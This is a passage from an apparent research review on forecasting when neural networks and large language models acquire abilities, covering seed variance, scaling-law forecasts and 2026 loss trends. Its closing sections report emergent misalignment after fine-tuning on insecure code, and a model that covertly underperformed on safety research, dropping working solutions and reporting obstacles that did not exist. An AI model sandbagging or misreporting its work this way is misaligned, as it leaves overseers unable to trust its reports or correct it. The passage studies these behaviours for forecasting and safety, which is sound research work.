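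Part of this spread comes from the test, which uses a single prompt and counts only the most probable token. Other prompts for the same task gave different times. But the change inside the network was real. The probability of the right token jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, and copying the attention patterns of a few heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one reproduced most of the improvement.

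The same paper includes an artificial task with 16 output bits, each of which depends on three input bits. Networks learned the rules for these bits abruptly, in an order that varied between seeds. Since all the rules have the same form, the data give little reason to expect any particular order.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained enough networks to see how results were distributed across runs. In one experiment, 80 transformers learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fit both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules disagree, a network scores 100% if it learned the grammatical rule and 0% if it learned the other. Most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer networks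 clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently.

If seven of ten networks score 100% and three score 0%, the average is 70%, but every network is at least 30 points away from it. A typical run of the three-layer networks does score about 70%, so the average alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Average times can mislead in the same way. If half of the runs reach a transition at step 2,000 and the other half at step 10,000, the average is step 6,000, although no run reaches the transition then.

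Two clusters also appeared in other tasks. With 200 seeds at each size, transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits split into those that could add 40-digit numbers and those that mostly couldn't. Zhao and colleagues also took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset the weights of its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained 80 versions on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10% they split into two clusters, and above 20% all scored about as well as guessing or better.

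The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the questions, so they are not just a result of marking answers right or wrong. Someone looking only at the distribution of the ordinary training loss would have missed the split, because that loss had only one cluster.

No network below a minimum size learned addition, and above that size the share of successes rose gradually. A plot with one run per size can therefore show a jump even though the probability of success changes smoothly, which matters for the dispute over emergent abilities in large models. These results describe networks at the end of training, and some of the failures might have succeeded with more steps, as with grokking.

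### Small changes early in training

The starting weights alone can produce large differences between runs. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion parameters varied considerably in benchmark accuracy even when they were trained on the same data in the same order.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how small a difference can make two training runs end in different loss basins. They trained an image classifier up to some step, made two copies, perturbed one, and finished training both on identical batches. They then measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. Two networks in the same basin have almost no barrier between them.

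Changing a single weight at the very start reliably produced a barrier, but the same change 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. By the halfway point, only very large perturbations, about a tenth the size of the initial weights, still produced one. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern with a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷. In one classifier, applying it before about step 2,500 led to a large barrier and different answers on test images, but applying it later had little effect. Rounding errors in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic are roughly this size, so repeating a run with the same seed on different hardware could produce a different network.

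A calculation from slightly wrong starting weights could therefore forecast the wrong solution. Forecasts of the final structure might become much more reliable once this sensitive period ends, but later training can be sensitive too. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned language models on new tasks, models with more pretraining were sometimes less stable.

Two runs can end with very different weights and still reach each stage at the same time. For example, suppose a two-layer linear network is copied with the sign of every weight reversed. The reversals in the two layers cancel, so both networks give the same outputs, and gradient descent keeps their weights exact opposites throughout training. They therefore learn each mode at exactly the same step. But at the midpoint between their final weights, every weight is zero and the network outputs zero, so there is a large loss barrier between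 them.

Symmetry is probably not the whole explanation for real runs. Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons to match the two copies as well as they could, and the barriers remained, which suggests that the copies compute different functions. Their stages could still coincide if the timing depends mainly on things they share, such as the data and the learning rate. In a linear network, the time also depends on the size of the starting weights, but only weakly. For a mode of strength 1, increasing the starting value from 0.001 to 0.0012 moves the halfway point from 3.45 to 3.36. The Pythia runs fit this account, since their predictions diverged while their stage times stayed similar.

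Neither perturbation study measured when developmental stages occurred, so this remains an inference. A direct test would be to perturb copies of a small language model at the start of training and check whether their induction heads form at the same step.

### Extrapolating the weights

Another way to forecast an individual run is to predict its future weights from its recent ones. Researchers have mostly tried this to skip training steps and save computation. According to *Gradient Flow Matching for Learning Update Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (2025), earlier methods called weight nowcasters typically predict only a few steps ahead.

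McEntire (2026), in *Leap+Verify*, tested simple extrapolation on two language models, with five seeds each and 2,000 steps per run. The linear version assumes that the weights will keep moving as they did over the last 50 steps:

predicted weights = current weights + (K/50) × (change over the last 50 steps)

K is the number of steps ahead being predicted. McEntire also sorted checkpoints into three regimes by comparing the model's internal activity on 100 fixed sentences with its activity 50 steps earlier. High similarity counts as stable, low similarity as chaotic, and anything between as intermediate. McEntire calls the intermediate regime "transition", but it isn't a transition between developmental stages. The table shows how often the predicted weights had a lower loss on unseen text than the current weights.

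| Steps ahead | 124 million parameters, intermediate | 124 million parameters, stable | 1.5 billion parameters, intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 24% | 37% |
| 10 | 3% | 19% | 31% |
| 25 | 1% | 6% | 23% |

For the larger model, the success rate fell to 6% at 100 steps. A looser test, which only required the predicted loss to be within 5% of the current loss, gave success rates close to 100% at five steps, but predicting no change in the weights would pass that test every time. Extrapolating from the optimizer's running averages of the gradients was far worse, with losses more than 100 times too high.

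The larger model was in the chaotic regime at 64% of its checkpoints. McEntire states that no method works in that regime, but reports tests only for the other two. Because McEntire didn't date any developmental transitions, the tests also don't show whether extrapolation fails around them. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that earlier work on weight prediction had not systematically examined how predictability changes with the stage of training.

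Straight-line extrapolation is likely to miss a transition. In a linear network with a mode of strength 1 and a starting value of 0.001, the network has learned 0.7% of the mode by t = 1. A straight line through those two points predicts that it will have learned about 2% by t = 3.45, when it has actually learned half. An exponential curve through the same points predicts the halfway point at t = 3.12, which is within 10% of the actual time, but this forecast requires knowing that early growth is exponential and which mode to measure.

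Extrapolation has worked over longer spans of training in reinforcement learning. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extended a straight line through the weights at steps 0 and 300. The resulting models' scores on a mathematics test rose until about step 900, then fell. This suggests that the weights were moving in a fairly constant direction. The result is less informative about transitions, because a test score can improve even if the predicted weights don't match those of the actual run.

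### Forecasts for one run or for many

For previous-token heads in Pythia, a forecaster who has seen a few seeds can predict roughly when they will form in the next run, but not in which layer. A monitor for these heads should therefore check every layer. For the question-formation task, the forecaster can estimate how probable each of the two likely rules is, but can't say before training which one a particular run will learn.

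Structure can also be more stable than timing. A Latin square is a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and column, such as the table for modular addition. *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (2026) reports that the kind of solution is a mathematical property of the table, while the grokking delay for a given table depends mostly on randomness in the optimization. The paper notes that its experiments don't establish that the two are independent.

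It is hard to estimate the probability that a run will acquire an ability from only a few runs. If seven of ten runs acquire it, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends from about 35% to 93%. With 56 successes in 80 runs, the interval narrows to about 59% to 80%. Even ten successes in ten runs are weak evidence that failures are rare, since an ability that fails to appear in 26% of runs would appear in all ten about one time in twenty.

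Developers can afford 80 runs only for small models, and the probability may differ for a large one. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the versions of Zhao and colleagues' half-billion-parameter model split into two clusters, but all 80 versions of a model three times as large learned to answer in the required format.

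## Abilities and undesired behaviour in large language models

A frontier lab has only one run of its largest model, so most forecasts for large language models come from comparing models of different sizes. Forecasting whether a finished model ten times larger will be able to add three-digit numbers is different from forecasting the step at which one model learns to add them during training, though the two are easily confused. A plot of scores against model size has one point per run, usually taken at the end, so a jump in the plot doesn't show that the score changed suddenly during any run.

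### Jumps between model sizes

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that such an ability cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training used about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations (13 billion parameters), and then did clearly better. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations, so predicting one family's threshold from the other's would have given an answer off by a factor of about five.

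Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring method often creates the apparent jump in ability. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, each token is right with probability p, and the test accepts only a perfect answer. The score is then p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score goes from 0.1% to 2.8%, which is barely visible on a plot. A further rise to 0.9 takes the score to 35%. On a test with 100 questions, a model with p = 0.5 would have about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong.

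"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens of each answer needed correcting, and found that performance improved much more smoothly with model size. Tests with more questions also showed that the small models were already better than guessing. Over 92% of the emergent abilities the paper found in BIG-Bench, a big collection of tests, appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or multiple choice.

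Smaller models can be useful for forecasting even when their scores are flat, because the probability they assign to the right tokens may show a trend that a forecaster can extend. But a curve that looks smooth afterwards may not have been predictable beforehand, and small errors in the forecast probability grow when every token in an answer must be right. For a ten-token answer, forecasting a probability of 0.90 per token when the true value is 0.93 gives a predicted score of 35% instead of 48%.

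Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified a further problem with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. On a four-option question, a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.3 answers correctly if the other three share the rest equally, but incorrectly if one of them gets 0.4. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how probability moves among the wrong options.

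The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump in scores. Addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues showed that a jump can appear by chance when only one model is trained at each size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports another kind of jump, found by comparing models by pretraining loss (the loss on ordinary text, before any fine-tuning) instead of size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size and whether or not their training was finished. On several benchmarks, including grade-school mathematics, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. Scores on continuous metrics showed a similar bend.

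If an ability depends only on the loss, small and large models acquire it at the same loss, and a forecast of a run's loss curve can be used to predict the training step at which the ability will appear. But the loss value of 2.2 applies only to one tokenizer and one set of test data, and researchers could find it only because some of their models had already passed it.

### Predicting scores before the large run

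Developers commonly forecast a model's benchmark score by fitting two formulas, one that predicts loss from compute and another that predicts the score from loss. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used a version of this method for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The first formula predicted the loss on the correct answers to ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The second, an S-shaped curve, converted that loss into accuracy. Meta fitted the second formula partly on its older Llama 2 models, which had already learned to answer many of the questions.

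OpenAI took a more direct route in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It forecast how often GPT-4 would solve coding problems by fitting

average of −log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where C is the training compute, and α and k are constants estimated on smaller models. A low pass rate carries a lot of information on this scale. For example, suppose all the problems are equally hard and the left side halves with each tenfold increase in compute. If it is 3.2 for a small model, the pass rate is 4%. With a thousand times more compute the left side falls to 0.4, which means a pass rate of 67%.

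Forecasting the logarithm of a pass rate requires every model to solve every problem at least occasionally, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and a safety forecaster would most want to know about problems like those. The GPT-4 Technical Report also includes a task in which models judge whether a bet was wise from its odds, ignoring how it turned out. Larger models did worse on this task until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecaster extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

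Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, dealt with the harder case, in which all the available models score no better than guessing. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a chosen set of examples. A model fine-tuned on a task starts to beat guessing at a higher loss than an ordinary model would, so the ability shows up in weaker models. More examples shift this point further. The method goes like this:

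1. Fine-tune several models, or several checkpoints of one model, on different numbers of examples.
2. For each number, find the loss at which scores rise above guessing.
3. Fit a formula for how this loss depends on the number of examples.
4. Extrapolate to the ordinary case, in which the model sees only a few examples in its prompt.

In the best cases, this predicted emergence in models with four times as much training compute. OpenAI predicted across a factor of a thousand, but that was an easier case because its small models could already solve the problems some of the time. For a single run with a fixed model size, compute is proportional to steps, so a factor of four would mean making the forecast a quarter of the way through training.

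Later researchers tried to get more information out of small models. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) refined the two-step approach with a series of models that take little compute to train. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) grouped test questions by how scores on them change with model size, fitted formulas only to the groups that behave predictably, and then estimated the score on the whole test. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh and colleagues, 2025) measured a small model's loss on worked solutions that frontier models had written, giving more weight to the tokens that matter for the task.

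| Forecast | Tasks | How far ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Coding problems, without the hardest | 1,000 times the compute | Accurate at most levels of difficulty |
| Meta | ARC Challenge | About 3,800 times the compute, for the first step | Slightly too low |
| Snell and colleagues | Four benchmarks, including MMLU and grade-school mathematics | Up to 4 times the compute | Right in some cases |
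| Bhagia and colleagues | Eight multiple-choice tasks | From small models that used 1% of the compute | Within 2 points on four tasks; 6.9 points off on average on the rest |
| Xu, Chen and colleagues | Eight benchmarks, including mathematics and coding | To a model with 70 billion parameters | About 1.5 points off on average |
| Koh and colleagues | Six reasoning benchmarks | From 1 billion parameters or fewer to as many as 32 billion | Better correlation than rival methods |

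These are impressive results for tasks that developers already care about. All the methods need a test for the ability, and the last one also needs a frontier model that can already solve the problems. None of them would have predicted an ability that developers had not already identified.

They may also make the field look more successful than it is. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data on 46 tasks and found that a simple linear relationship between loss and score held for 39% of them. Seemingly harmless changes, such as measuring the loss on a different validation set, could alter the trend completely.

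Pretraining is also no longer the only long stage of training, since most frontier models then go through reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of such a run, and the curve predicted the pass rate at 100,000 GPU-hours well. This is a real forecast within a single run, but an easy one, because the pass rate was already rising smoothly and was measured on problems similar to those in training.

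### The loss trend changed in 2026

Forecasts based on loss require predicting the loss itself. Until late 2026, outsiders had little data on how loss had changed at the leading labs. Then *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported how it had changed across 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of its own code that the company had kept out of training.

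The measure is log-perplexity, which is the same as the pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the calculation as taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over all the tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

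In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

This has a large effect on dates. If an ability appears once the loss is 0.1 below its value at the break, reaching that point takes four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. A forecaster who had fitted the old line perfectly and knew the exact threshold would still have been wrong by almost four years. A good fit on earlier models doesn't prevent this error, because those models contain no information about a change in how the lab trains later ones.

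The size of the break is fairly uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's full range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays a concern that the published figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. The post describes this as unlikely but possible, since the held-out sample is small. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

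The forecast depends on why the trend changed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then in early 2026 fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power it already had. If that is right, the fast rate is partly catch-up and should slow down. Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, in which case progress would outpace even the new trend. The data after the break cover less than a year, and a straight line fitted to them can't distinguish these explanations.

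The lab is in a better position than outsiders because, if it changes its training recipe, it can train small models with the new recipe and fit a new scaling law before starting the large run. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a lab can fit a scaling law only for a recipe it already has, so it can't forecast much further ahead than its own next models.

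### Loss and ability drift apart

The second formula, which predicts ability from loss, can also go out of date. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss by definition does not measure.

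Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this drift in 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula based on the base model's loss and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the index. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best open-weight models were improving overall. A formula fitted at the start of the period without the date would therefore have given predictions about ten points too low by the end. Including the date helps only while reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training keep improving at the same pace. The 90% figure also comes from the models used to fit the formula, so it doesn't measure how well the formula would predict next year's models.

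The trends in benchmark scores and pretraining loss have changed at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index started rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in those years. The trend in the loss did change sharply in 2026, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own has shown a matching change, as Techkoll reports. METR's researchers hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores with little change in the loss. Whether or not this is right, a forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration and might have expected too much from the 2026 change.

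This matters for Pachocki's policy proposal that labs agree on limits to the loss and not cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Choosing a sensible limit requires knowing roughly what lies beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, objected that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. This is a little overstated, since OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding scores, but it seems fair for the list of abilities as a whole and for anything that no earlier model could do.

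### Emergent misalignment

Undesired behaviour is harder to forecast than benchmark scores, partly because developers often don't know which behaviour to test for. The best-known example is in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws that the accompanying text didn't mention. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the earlier paper was published had not expected this result.

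Turner and colleagues then looked for a transition during fine-tuning. To keep the setup simple enough to inspect, they froze a 14-billion-parameter model and trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. In its simplest form, the adapter adds a single direction to the model's internal activity. During training on bad medical advice, this direction turned sharply within a short window, and the size of the gradient peaked at about the same time. When the researchers multiplied the adapter's effect to make it easier to see, the share of misaligned answers also rose quickly around that point.

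The link between a change in the weights and a change in behaviour is good evidence for a real transition, but it is weak as a forecast. Detecting the turn requires comparing the adapter's direction before and after each step, so checkpoints are needed from both sides. Identifying a peak in the gradient also requires measurements from before and after it.

Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, used a model's answers to find when its behaviour changed during training. They measured how much the distribution of answers differed before and after each candidate training step, and placed the transition where the difference was greatest. They also had a language model grade the answers for properties described in plain English, such as alignment or verbosity, to find how much of the total change each property accounts for. This breakdown is useful because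 a fine-tuned model may change in several ways at once, and only some of them are worrying.

Arnold and Lörch found that the behaviour changed later than one would infer from the gradient peak. If this holds generally, the peak could give advance warning of the change. But they were comparing two ways of dating a transition they already knew about. Nobody fixed an alarm threshold in advance and tested it on new runs. The gradient can also peak during harmless fine-tuning, so there could be many false alarms. Hennick and Corlouer's covariance signal, which also changed early in emergent misalignment, has not been tested on new runs with a preset threshold either.

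Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) came closer to a forecast before training in *Persona Vectors*. They found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery by comparing answers that show the trait with answers that don't. They then measured how far a set of training examples lies along each direction, compared with the answers the model would have given by itself. The larger the difference, the more the trait tended to increase after fine-tuning on those examples. A developer can therefore screen a dataset without training on it, but only for traits that someone has already thought of. The method predicts how much a trait will change but not when, though timing matters little in a short fine-tuning run.

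### A behaviour found after training

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an undesired behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's frontier models. Staff had seen the model drop solutions that worked and report obstacles that didn't exist. To measure this, OpenAI compared matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of graded items when the prompt presented the work as AI capabilities research and about 10% when it was presented as safety research, and the model didn't disclose the lower effort.

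The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap, so a forecaster extrapolating from it would have predicted none for Astra. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks, like teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI also found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so pretraining loss can't help forecast that growth. OpenAI did not find exactly why the gap grew.

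The gap grew over many training steps, which is encouraging because a developer could measure it at each checkpoint and extrapolate, without having to catch a sudden transition. But the developer would need to know to compare the two framings, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

Early measurement would also take a lot of testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 490 graded items for each framing. Detecting a difference between 14% and 16% takes about 5,000. Both figures assume independent items, but items from the same coding task usually aren't independent, so the real numbers would probably be higher. Comparing matched tasks in pairs would reduce them somewhat. A developer would have to repeat the tests at each checkpoint for every behaviour that someone had thought to worry about.
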